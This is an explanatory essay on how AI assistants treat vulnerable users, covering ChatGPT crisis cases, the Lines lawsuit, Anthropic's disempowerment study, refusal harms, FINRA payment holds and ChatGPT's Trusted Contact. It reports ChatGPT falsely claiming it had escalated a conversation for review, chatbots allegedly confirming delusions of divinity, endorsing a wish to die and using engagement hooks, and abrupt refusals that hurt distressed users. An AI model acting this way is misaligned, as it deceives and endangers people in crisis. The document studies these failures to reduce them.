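Developers can test for some of this before they release an assistant. They could rerun a conversation, adding that the simulated user's son wants him to stay in the flat, and check whether the assistant gives more reasons for staying. They could also swap the order of the options, or have people who don't know the family's wishes compare the assistant's summaries with the full transcripts. A real user can't run these tests on his own assistant, and he may not notice that it is leading him. Researchers have begun to measure this problem in real chatbot conversations.

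The son may have bought the assistant, chosen its settings and arranged to receive its reports. In the study by Meng and colleagues, one woman's son had decided which features to turn on, and this may have been what she wanted. But the assistant should tell the man in the flat, in words he can follow, whether his son will read what he says about moving. If the man asks the assistant to keep part of the conversation private and it can't, it should tell him before he continues.

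He may also ask what the assistant would do. Refusing to answer could leave him feeling more alone with the decision, and the assistant can give an opinion without steering him if it first lets him explain what matters to him, ties the opinion to his reasons, and says what would count against it. It might tell him that more help at home seems worth trying first because he loves the garden, but that another fall could change that. If he then says he'd rather move after all, the assistant should record that in the note as readily as it would have recorded a wish to stay.

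## Chatbot conversations with users in mental health crisis

An assistant can mislead a user by agreeing with him as well as by steering him. Agreeing readily is especially dangerous when the user believes that God has chosen him or that nobody would miss him if he died. Several such conversations from 2025 have since become public, some at great length.

### A promise to escalate that ChatGPT could not keep

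In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Their conversations lasted nearly a month and ran to more than a million words. Brooks let Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyse the full transcript. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) pays particular attention to what happened after Brooks realised that these beliefs were false.

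Brooks told ChatGPT that someone needed to report the conversation to OpenAI. It answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When he questioned this, it claimed that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had also flagged the conversation manually. A few hours later he asked for an update, and it told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a high-severity incident. It had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a human review and can't see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation.

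A false promise of help can be worse than no promise, because the user may stop looking for help elsewhere. Brooks was sceptical enough to contact OpenAI himself. Adler mentions that another distressed user, who died in April 2025, had believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to the company's executives.

OpenAI's support staff didn't help Brooks much either. He reported severe psychological harm and offered them the transcripts. After an automated exchange, they explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. When he asked for the safety or legal team, they sent a general message about chatbots making mistakes. A third attempt went no better. So even if ChatGPT had been able to escalate the conversation, it isn't clear that anyone suitable would have read the report.

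Adler recommends giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. Both measures take little effort, and neither requires the chatbot to recognise that a user is unwell.

### A therapist who did not know

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how her family discovered months later that she had been confiding in a ChatGPT therapist she called Harry, in a conversation nearly 1,800 pages long. Her human therapist didn't know she was suicidal, and she hadn't told her parents or her best friend how bad things were.

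ChatGPT did recommend 988, the American suicide and crisis line, but nobody knows whether she called. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs a connection to a human trained to assess suicide risk, and that AI tools don't provide that connection.

Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. She may be right, but we can't tell from the transcript whether Rottenberg would have told her therapist or nobody if she had had no chatbot. Since she already had a therapist, an assistant could have offered to help her write down what she wanted to say at her next appointment, and asked afterwards whether she had managed to say it.

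### The allegations in the Lines lawsuit

In July 2026 Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. His complaint is reportedly the first to focus on the company's impact on disabled people (So, 2026, *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death*). Lines's account in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) consists of allegations, not court findings.

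Lines says that by autumn 2024 he had told ChatGPT about his diagnosis and medication. In February 2025 he had a manic episode on a plane, which led to an altercation with the crew. On 1 March he told ChatGPT that he believed he was "the son of man", then that he worried he was in "a crazy delusion". ChatGPT allegedly called his experience a spiritual awakening and possibly a divine calling, and treated his doubt as part of the process. Three weeks later he accused it of manipulating him, and it tried to prove that it was real. The next day he had doubts again, and ChatGPT, which by then was speaking to him as Jesus, assured him that he was not delusional.

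In late March he asked ChatGPT for help. He alleges that it continued the role-play, endorsed his wish to die and told him that other people would carry on unaffected. Paramedics found him unconscious, and he spent almost two weeks in hospital. On 5 April he tried to end contact with ChatGPT, which allegedly replied with long messages that drew him back in.

If this account is accurate, Lines questioned his own belief at least three times, and each time ChatGPT talked him out of his doubts. Someone who can still ask whether he is deluded may be able to take in a plain answer. Without diagnosing mania or deciding whether he had capacity, ChatGPT could have told him that it was a computer program, that it had no reason to think he was Jesus, and that his worry was a good reason to ring his doctor that day. His diagnosis, which alone would have been weak evidence of a crisis, was much stronger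 evidence when combined with the incident on the plane and a sudden preoccupation with religion.

Lines's lawyers chose which messages to quote. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT переконував чоловіка, що він Ісус* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Ars Technica's reporting, ChatGPT advised him to get professional help in some conversations but confirmed his delusion in others. He had also been manic before most of the conversations he complains about, so it is hard to say how much worse they made him.

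OpenAI said it was reviewing the lawsuit and that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support, according to *California Man With Bipolar Disorder Says ChatGPT Fueled Delusions*, a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. The company withdrew an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, the model Lines had used, too flattering. That update can't explain what happened to Lines, because his worst conversations took place in March. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

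Later models probably respond better. After an October 2025 update, the share of ChatGPT's answers that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27 to 92 per cent on prompts about psychosis and from 77 to 91 per cent on prompts about suicide, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that OpenAI built its new mental health tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The scores measure compliance with OpenAI's own rules, not whether users came to less harm.

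### How many users show signs of a crisis

The most widely quoted estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In a given week, about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 per cent have conversations that explicitly suggest suicidal planning or intent. The corresponding shares of messages are 0.01 and 0.05 per cent, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

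Altman claimed 800 million weekly users at the time, so these rates amount to about 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with possible suicidal plans. In August 2026 NPR applied the 2025 rate for possible suicidal plans, 0.15 per cent, to 900 million users and arrived at 1.35 million.

Small labelling errors can greatly distort rates this low. If OpenAI's method wrongly labelled one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would account for 0.05 of the 0.07 per cent it reported. The rate could also be too low, because the method can't count people who hide what they are thinking. The figures are based on signs in text, not diagnoses, and they don't show how many of these people ChatGPT made better or worse.

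*"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61 per cent of the "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre were people having their first episode of psychosis. People in a first episode usually have no diagnosis to disclose, so a safeguard that depended on users mentioning one, as Lines did, would miss many of them. Cases from one centre can't show how common the problem is.

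### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a developer builds a detector for psychosis and mania that flags 90 per cent of the users who show real signs (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99 per cent of the others unflagged (its specificity). These figures are invented for illustration. The table shows the results for a million users if OpenAI's estimate of 0.07 per cent is right.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
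|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| No such signs | 9,993 | 989,307 | 999,300 |
| Total | 10,623 | 989,377 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the 10,623 alarms, or about 6 per cent, would be correct. In general, if *p* is the share of users in crisis, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of correct alarms is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)). The second term in the denominator, which represents false alarms, is much larger than the first because so few users are in crisis. For suicidal planning, at 0.15 per cent, about 12 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The detector would need a specificity of about 99.94 per cent for half of its psychosis alarms to be correct.

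If an alarm automatically called the police, about 16 of every 17 people affected would be novelists, believers, worried relatives or others who had only sounded unwell. Armed officers would go to some of their homes. Even an alert to someone the user had chosen in advance, as with ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, would usually be a false alarm if it depended on this detector alone.

Human review before any drastic step would help, but it would require a large staff. With 900 million weekly users, the detector would raise about 9.6 million alarms a week. At five minutes per alarm, OpenAI would need about 20,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

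A false alarm does little harm if the assistant only stops agreeing with a strange claim and asks the user how he has been sleeping. His reply is also new evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that judging by the replies would keep the flag on 80 per cent of the flagged users who are in crisis and remove it from 95 per cent of those who aren't. About 504 people in crisis and 500 others would still be flagged, so about half of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because the two checks would tend to be wrong about the same people. For example, a novelist who writes convincingly as a manic narrator might answer the question in character.

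The low overall rate of crisis doesn't excuse failing to respond to Lines. Few users who mention a bipolar diagnosis, describe a recent manic episode and sincerely claim to be Jesus are well. If even one in five people in that position were in crisis, about 96 per cent of the same detector's flags would be correct, provided it hadn't already used those facts to flag them.

The hypothetical detector also misses 70 users in every million, and raising its threshold to reduce false alarms would make it miss more. Real safeguards can fail too. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that alerts meant for the parents of suicidal teenagers did not reach them. An assistant should therefore behave sensibly whether or not an alarm has been raised. For example, it should decline to confirm that a user is a prophet in any conversation.

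### Vulnerable users in 1.5 million conversations

OpenAI's estimates describe users but not how the chatbot treated them. The largest study of that question is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic and two academic partners. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from a single week in December 2025. A small model first removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest, so the researchers did not have to read them. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's.

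The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They also rated how vulnerable each user seemed.

| Vulnerability | The user's state |
|---|---|
| None | Stable, with good judgment and adequate support |
| Mild | Under some stress but coping, with support intact |
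| Moderate | In acute distress, going through major disruption, or with compromised decision-making capacity |
| Severe | With severely compromised capacity, for example in an acute crisis or imminent danger |

About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. The scale combines distress and upheaval with impaired judgment, and one person can account for many conversations, so this figure is not the share of users who lack capacity.

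Sharma and colleagues found that in 0.076 per cent of conversations, Claude's behaviour carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. OpenAI's similar figure of 0.07 per cent measures the share of users who seemed unwell, rather than how often the assistant responded badly.

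Claude most often endorsed false beliefs the user already held, and seldom invented them. The user then built on its endorsement. In one group of conversations, it treated users' claims to be a prophet or a divine being as literal truth, with words like "CONFIRMED", and didn't suggest seeing a professional. Lines alleges very similar behaviour by ChatGPT, so the problem isn't limited to one company's retired model. The risk of disempowerment also rose with the user's vulnerability. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result.

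Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowering the user got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which the user had apparently come to believe something false. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs, probably because many of them expressed regret.

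This is a problem for developers who train models on user feedback, because a man who thinks he is a prophet will probably reward the reply that agrees with him. But the ratings don't prove that people prefer disempowering answers. They apply to whole conversations, come only from users who chose to give them, and don't show how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a system that scores answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts. Selecting the answers it scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. This kind of training may therefore not be the main cause of the problem, but it may also fail to remove it.

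The study covers one company's product, and the classifiers make mistakes. Since the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, they couldn't tell what most people did afterwards. A delusion that grows over weeks, as Brooks's did, may look mild in any single conversation.

### How people experience refusals

Developers could have the assistant refuse or end the conversation in such cases. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects people who use chatbots for mental health support. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals. Only 13 of the users surveyed had experienced a refusal while seeking support.

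Some described it as a loss. One man became angry and sad and said it "felt like I was losing a friend". A woman felt ashamed when the chatbot told her she was bringing up something inappropriate. When another man remarked that alcohol tired him more as he got older, the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He felt it was no longer on his side and began to worry about what the company might do with his information. One professional feared that a hopeless person would conclude that even the AI didn't want to help.

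Referrals to other services also caused problems. The woman who had felt ashamed distrusted 988 because its staff had once checked her location and because a call can bring the police. She has a disability, and found suggestions to take a walk outside worse than useless. But the man who had felt he was losing a friend later decided ChatGPT "did the right thing" by telling him to seek help, and wished he had listened sooner. He lives ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, which must have made the advice easier to follow.

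The survey ratings were less negative than the interviews. Participants rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, where 4 is neutral. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Together, the two groups rated the long-term effects (4.07) more favourably than the short-term ones (3.49). Tang and colleagues took most of the examples from news stories and Reddit posts, where people are more likely to report bad experiences.

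Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call this kind of injury "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They compare such a refusal to a therapist dropping a patient without warning, which professional ethics forbids. The paper is a viewpoint article with no new data, and its main example is one anonymous post on the Chinese platform RedNote by a user whose chatbot broke off a conversation about trauma and self-harm.

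The two works provide reasonable evidence that refusals can hurt distressed people, but only weak evidence about how often or how badly. Neither followed users over time to see whether a refusal made them less safe or less likely to seek help.

### Carrying on, or ending the conversation

The evidence against continuing the conversation also has gaps, since it rests on a few terrible cases and one set of unproven allegations. But continuing could do much graver harm than stopping. If a chatbot could only play the role of God to a suicidal man or end the conversation, ending it would be better.

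Lines is asking the court to order OpenAI to end conversations automatically when users discuss self-harm or suicide methods. In his case, this might have stopped the role-play. But the rule would also cut off a user who says he has just hurt himself, when he most needs to hear that he should call an ambulance. It would also cut off a mother asking how to keep her son safe, and a man who wants to describe an attempt he survived ten years ago. Users would learn which words end the conversation and avoid them, which would make a crisis harder to recognise.

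An assistant can immediately stop taking part in something harmful and still keep talking to the user, much as a surgeon who has to stop operating may still close the wound. It ends the role-play and refuses to give any information that would help the user hurt themselves.

Ni and Yang propose that the chatbot explain its limits before any crisis arises. When a dangerous subject comes up, it would slow down, acknowledge the user's feelings, explain in plain language what it can't do, and make clear that this is a limit of the system and not the user's fault. It would then offer two or more choices, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline, and check whether the plan suits the user. Users in the study by Tang and colleagues asked for similar things. They wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing, and one suggested a "listening mode" in which a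 user could keep writing while the chatbot said little.

An assistant following this sequence has to acknowledge a user's feelings without confirming the beliefs behind them. If a man thinks his neighbours are watching him, the assistant can say "That sounds frightening", but "You're right to be frightened" would imply that they are. Ni and Yang also suggest closing with an invitation to come back and continue, which would have had drawbacks as well as benefits for Rottenberg, who was already confiding in a chatbot instead of her therapist. It would be better to ask whom she is going to talk to next.

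Suppose a man writes to his assistant at four in the morning that he hasn't slept for three days and has received a mission. He wants it to send his resignation to his employer. The assistant tells him that it is a program and can't confirm a mission, and that going without sleep can make ideas feel more certain than they are. It holds the letter until he has slept and talked to someone he trusts, since he can resign just as easily later. It asks whether this has happened to him before and who helped. It keeps its replies short and doesn't end them with an intriguing question about the mission, because continuing the conversation keeps him awake. Lines alleges that ChatGPT regularly ended its replies with such questions.

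If the man mentions wanting to die, the assistant asks him directly whether he is in danger now. One professional interviewed by Tang and colleagues said clinicians become more concerned as a patient reports a plan, the means to carry it out and an earlier attempt. An assistant can use the same signs to judge how urgently to push for human help, but it isn't a trained assessor and shouldn't tell him he is safe. If he has already hurt himself, it tells him to call an ambulance before anything else, gives him the number and helps him work out what to say. If it can't contact anyone for him, it tells him so, which ChatGPT failed to do with Brooks.

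The man may also tell the assistant to leave him alone. It should then give him a crisis line number and let him end the conversation, without the long appeals that Lines says he received. He is entitled to stop talking to a chatbot whether or not he has the capacity to make larger decisions.

Staying in the conversation is safer only if the model can keep declining the dangerous part. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that safety guardrails sometimes start to fail. If an assistant has spent weeks telling a man that he is divine, its earlier replies may keep leading it back to the same role. It might then be better for the developer to end that conversation and start a new one without the old material, after telling him why and offering him a person to contact.

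Nobody has shown that this middle course saves lives. Ni and Yang present their sequence as a hypothesis, and the people Tang and colleagues interviewed were mostly imagining what they would have liked. A trial could compare the middle course with ordinary refusals and measure both whether people reached human help within a day or two and how they felt when the conversation ended. Measuring only satisfaction might favour a chatbot that agrees with everything.

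## Temporary holds and contacts chosen in advance: banks and ChatGPT

An assistant can urge a distressed or confused user to call someone, but it may not know whom to suggest, and the user may not make the call. Users can help by naming a person in advance. American brokerage firms have asked clients to do this since 2018, and ChatGPT has offered it since May 2026. Neither scheme lets the contact make decisions for the person who named them. Brokers can also delay a suspicious payment.

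### Whom a broker may call

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates brokerage firms in the United States, but not ordinary banks. FINRA's *4512. Customer Account Information* requires a firm to make reasonable efforts to get the name and details of a trusted contact, an adult it may call about the client's account. A client who won't name anyone can still open the account.

When she opens the account, the firm must tell her in writing that it may discuss with the contact possible financial exploitation, her current contact details, her health, and whether anyone is her guardian or holds a power of attorney. She therefore learns about these disclosures while she can still refuse them. But the rule doesn't require firms to let her choose among the topics, so she may be unable to let the firm tell her brother about a strange payment without also letting it discuss her health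 with him.

Firms don't have to ask institutional clients, which include individuals with at least $50 million in assets. This exemption seems odd because a very rich person with dementia is an attractive target.

### How a temporary hold works

A second rule, number 2165, lets a firm delay a payment. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-11* introduced it together with the trusted contact, and both took effect in February 2018. According to Financial Advisor, a trade magazine, the rule on delays protects everyone aged 65 or over, and younger adults who the firm believes cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment.

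The firm must reasonably believe that someone has financially exploited the client, is doing so, or has tried or will try to. It doesn't have to believe she lacks decision-making capacity, so the rule avoids the hardest question in the earlier cases. But the rule wouldn't cover the designer who orders £6,000 of cameras while manic, unless someone was taking advantage of her.

FINRA's *Attachment A* (2022), which contains the current wording on holds, sets a stricter condition for each extension.

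| Stage | Maximum length | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|
| First hold | 15 business days | Start an internal review immediately and give notice within two business days |
| First extension | 10 more business days | Find that the review supports its belief |
| Second extension | 30 more business days | Also report the matter to a state regulator, a state agency or a court |

The total is 55 business days, or about eleven weeks. A state regulator, agency or court can end the hold sooner or prolong it.

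The firm must give its reason for the hold to the trusted contact and to everyone authorised to use the account, which normally includes the client. It may leave out anyone it can't reach or suspects of the exploitation. If the woman who was wiring her savings had named her nephew as her contact, and her broker suspected him, the broker wouldn't have to tell him about the hold. The firm must also record who authorised the hold. Its written procedures must identify the staff with that authority by title, according to Moore & Van Allen's *FINRA’s Expansion of Safeguards to Prevent the Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*.

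Until 2022, a firm could place a hold only on money or securities leaving the account. JD Supra (2022) reports that it can now also place a hold on a trade. Under the old rule, the woman's broker could have stopped the wire but not the sale of her index fund.

A client can't end a hold by objecting to it. She can explain the payment to the firm or take her case to a regulator or a court, but the rule gives her no right of appeal, and the firm that placed the hold is the first to review it. A capable client who understands the risk and wants to pay anyway may have to wait three weeks. This is a real intrusion, but a milder one than a finding of incapacity, because the money stays hers and the hold expires unless the firm can justify more time.

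FINRA's rule on holds doesn't require firms to place them, so a firm that notices an obvious fraud and pays anyway hasn't broken it. The rule only protects firms that follow it from discipline under three other FINRA rules.

### Whether holds work

There is little evidence on whether temporary holds work. FINRA reviewed its protections for older investors, concluded that they had provided "helpful and effective tools", and proposed longer holds. It relied on feedback from interested parties, which can show that firms find the rule useful but not how much money it saves. There seem to be no public figures on how many holds firms place or how many of the delayed payments were legitimate.

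The second figure matters more for deciding how long holds should last. A firm hears about the fraud it stopped, but it may never learn that a client lost a flat because her deposit arrived late. Brokers also earn fees on money that stays with them, so they have a reason to find withdrawals suspicious. FINRA sensibly limits this by requiring firms to involve an outside authority before the longest extension, but the requirement applies only after five weeks.

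### How ChatGPT's Trusted Contact works

According to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, OpenAI introduced alerts for parents of teenagers in September 2025, after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death. It extended the idea to adults on 7 May 2026 with Trusted Contact (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

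The user nominates one adult in her settings. ChatGPT sends that person an invitation explaining the role, and the feature turns on only if they accept within a week. If they decline or don't answer, she can choose someone else.

From then on, an automated system checks her conversations for signs that she may be at serious risk of harming herself. If it finds any, ChatGPT tells her that OpenAI may notify her contact. It also encourages her to contact that person herself and suggests ways to start the conversation.

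A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the conversation. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app, saying that suicide came up in a worrying way and asking the contact to check on her. The message doesn't quote or attach any of the chat.

OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* tells contacts that they aren't responsible for keeping the user safe. It advises them to find a private moment, listen, and ask directly whether the user is thinking about suicide, since research shows that asking doesn't increase suicidal thoughts. If the user may be in immediate danger, it advises contacts to call emergency services.

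ChatGPT falsely promised Allan Brooks this kind of escalation in 2025. Under the new scheme, a separate monitoring system flags the concern and a person decides whether to send the alert, so the model in the conversation still doesn't make the decision. The user can also ask ChatGPT whether her contact is active, which should make false promises less likely if the answer is reliable.

### How the two schemes differ

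| | Broker's temporary hold | ChatGPT's Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable belief that someone is exploiting the client | Signs of serious suicide risk in a conversation |
| Human review | By the firm, after the hold begins | By OpenAI's reviewers, before the alert goes out |
| What the contact learns | That there is a hold, and why | That the user discussed suicide in a worrying way |
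| What it delays | A payment or trade, for up to 55 business days | Nothing |
| How the user can object | By persuading the firm, a regulator or a court | By removing the contact |
| If the contact may be dangerous | The firm needn't tell them | OpenAI describes no exception |

The two schemes put human review at different points, and both choices seem right. A broker who waits for a review may lose the money, while a payment held by mistake can go out the next day. A disclosure can't be undone, because a contact who has read that his sister is suicidal can't forget it. An assistant that can do both should therefore be quicker to hold a payment than to tell anyone about it.

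A broker can hold a payment even if the client hasn't named a contact or agreed to holds, while OpenAI can send an alert only if the user has chosen a contact and that person has agreed to receive alerts.

### Gaps in Trusted Contact

The scheme covers very little of what can go wrong. OpenAI's announcement referred to self-harm, but its more recent *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* refers only to suicide, so it is unclear whether the scheme still covers someone who injures herself without wanting to die. It doesn't cover Brooks's belief that he had to save the internet, a manic spending spree, or a confused transfer to a fraudster. Michael Lines, who is suing OpenAI, says he spent weeks discussing whether he was divine before he talked about dying. A contact alerted only to the talk of dying would have heard weeks after the discussions of divinity began.

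Adding psychosis and mania as triggers would be difficult, partly because most alarms about these rare conditions would be false. A user who has been ill before could narrow the trigger by describing her own early signs, as people do in self-binding directives. "Tell my sister if I say I've stopped taking lithium" gives the reviewers something much more definite to look for than "tell my sister if I seem manic".

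The user can also cancel the protection when she most needs it. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* describes a removal process with a confirmation step and mentions no waiting period. Because ChatGPT warns her before the review, she could presumably remove her contact before the review ends. The contact gets a message about the removal, which might prompt a phone call. But the message may not alarm them, since OpenAI tells contacts that people can lose the role for several reasons, including being too young.

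A three-day delay before removal takes effect would close this gap, but it would leave a user stuck with a contact she has just realised is dangerous. It would probably be better to let her choose the delay when she signs up, and skip it if she names a replacement who accepts. She would then always have a contact, but it need not be the person she now fears. Oddly, it is currently the contact who may have to wait. OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* warns that processing a contact's request to leave can take a week.

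An abusive contact is the most serious problem. A controlling husband could insist that his wife nominate him. If she then tells ChatGPT that she can't go on living with him, he gets an alert that she has been talking about suicide. He might use it to persuade a family court that she is unstable, or start reading her phone. Per Capita's *AI's Next Safety Test*, written before Trusted Contact existed, objected that chatbot safeguards focus on the user's own distress and do little for people endangered by those around them.

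OpenAI's reviewers can notice this because they read the conversation in which she describes him. They should be able to withhold the alert and have ChatGPT offer her a domestic violence helpline instead. FINRA's exception for a contact under suspicion shows that such a rule can work. It wouldn't cover every case, since a frightened user may not mention the abuse.

Each ChatGPT account can also have only one contact, who may be asleep or on a plane, whereas FINRA's rule on holds allows several. To change the contact's phone number, the user must remove the contact and wait for them to accept again. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that setting up the feature may be hard for someone already in crisis, and the protection doesn't begin until the contact accepts. The feature therefore suits people who are well now and expect bad periods later. OpenAI's announcement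 and help pages don't report how many people have signed up, how often the reviewers meet their target, or whether contacts reach users in time.

### The privacy objection

NDTV notes that many people treat ChatGPT as the only "person" they feel safe talking to, and that some may see an alert as a breach of privacy. This objection has some force, because a user might tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts on the assumption that her mother won't find out. If she comes to expect an alert, she may stop mentioning them. The alert could also appear on the contact's locked phone, where anyone nearby might read her name next to the word "suicide".

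OpenAI answers that the feature is optional, that the user chooses the contact and is warned before any alert is sent, and that the contact never sees the chat. According to its help page, no conversation goes to human review under this scheme unless ChatGPT has told the user. This is a good answer for somebody who signed up freely, but a weaker one for a user who agreed two years ago and has since fallen out with her contact. OpenAI should therefore remind users occasionally whom they have named.

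Because the alert is short, the contact also can't tell whether she described a plan for tonight or a bad week last winter, and may call the police when she only needed a visit. OpenAI advises users to talk to the contact beforehand about what sort of check-in would help. It could also let the user write part of the alert while she is well. "Please ring me, and if I don't pick up, ring Anna, who has a key" would be more useful to a worried friend than a link to general advice, and it would reveal only what she had decided to reveal.

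### What the law requires of chatbots

No California law requires a company to contact anyone about a suicidal adult. SB 243, which the governor approved in October 2025, applies to chatbots that respond in a humanlike way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says that general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify.

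The company must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish the details. The protocol must require the chatbot to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. Giving the user a phone number at that point satisfies the duty to refer, even if the user never calls it. From July 2027 the company must also send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

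Two bills in 2026 proposed to go further. The more ambitious, AB 1988, would have required companies to interrupt conversations with users of any age. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), the chatbot would have warned a user the first time she credibly expressed an intention to harm herself or someone else. If she did so again within 72 hours, it would have stopped replying until a human moderator read the conversation and decided what to do.

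AB 1988 passed the Assembly, but its author cancelled the last scheduled hearing in the Senate committee on 26 June 2026. GovBuddy's record, last checked in early July, shows no later action. CalMatters (2026) is already preparing its bill tracker for the 2027–28 session, so the bill has almost certainly lapsed.

Requiring a person to decide was the best part of the bill. But the bill set no deadline for the moderator, and a pause that could last all night is almost the same as ending the conversation. An earlier draft had fixed the pause at 20 minutes. Some people may also find the conversation protective. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* cites a Stanford study in which 3 per cent of young adults using a companion chatbot said it had temporarily halted their suicidal thoughts. This is self-reported, but it is a reason to test a forced pause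 before making it compulsory.

The other bill, SB 1119, became law on 10 September 2026. It keeps the crisis protocol for all users and adds duties towards children from July 2027. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) is less strict. A company that determines there is a credible and imminent threat must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both.

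A company that chooses to notify the parent must tell the child, and must not notify the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. Trusted Contact has no such exception. The law also requires the company to notify a parent, "if practicable", when it knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, but that provision doesn't repeat the exception.

British users have less specific protection. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) describes a legal analysis of four imagined cases, including a wellbeing assistant that fails to direct a deteriorating user to professional help and a personal assistant that manages someone's money badly. The analysis found significant gaps in every case. An assistant sold as emotional support probably doesn't count as a medical device, and a user who loses money may be unable to get evidence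 of how the assistant made its decision.

### A 24-hour hold on a payment

Suppose a 58-year-old man lets his AI assistant pay his bills. When he set it up, he agreed that it would wait 24 hours before sending more than £2,000 to a new account. One evening, he tells it to send £9,500 to his builder, whose new bank details arrived by email that afternoon, and says the builder needs the money that night.

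The builder may really have changed banks, but fraudsters also send emails like this. Nothing suggests that the man lacks capacity, and he is too young for a broker to hold his payment under FINRA's rule unless he has an impairment. The assistant's authority to wait comes from his own earlier agreement. It should send him a message such as this:

"I haven't sent the £9,500. You asked me to wait 24 hours before paying more than £2,000 to a new account, and these details only arrived by email today. Could you ring your builder on a number you've used before, not one from the email? When the hold ends at 9.40 tomorrow evening, I'll ask you whether to send the money, and I won't send it unless you say yes. You can cancel the payment at any time. If waiting would cause you a problem, someone on our support team can review the hold tonight. I haven't told anyone else about this."

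Each part of the message prevents a particular mistake. If the man didn't know the money was still in his account, he might assume he had paid the builder, or pay him twice. If he didn't know the reason for the hold, he couldn't correct it, perhaps by saying he had already checked the new details in person. Without an end time, he couldn't tell the builder when to expect the money. He also needs to know what happens if he forgets to reply.

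The assistant shouldn't tell him that he seems confused or that the builder is a criminal, because either claim could be wrong. AB 1988 contained a good rule on this, although it concerned suicidal users. The rule barred companies from describing a pause as a punishment or giving the user a diagnosis. The assistant also shouldn't imply that his account is frozen. The hold covers only what the assistant does, so if he asks whether he can pay through his bank's app, it should say yes.

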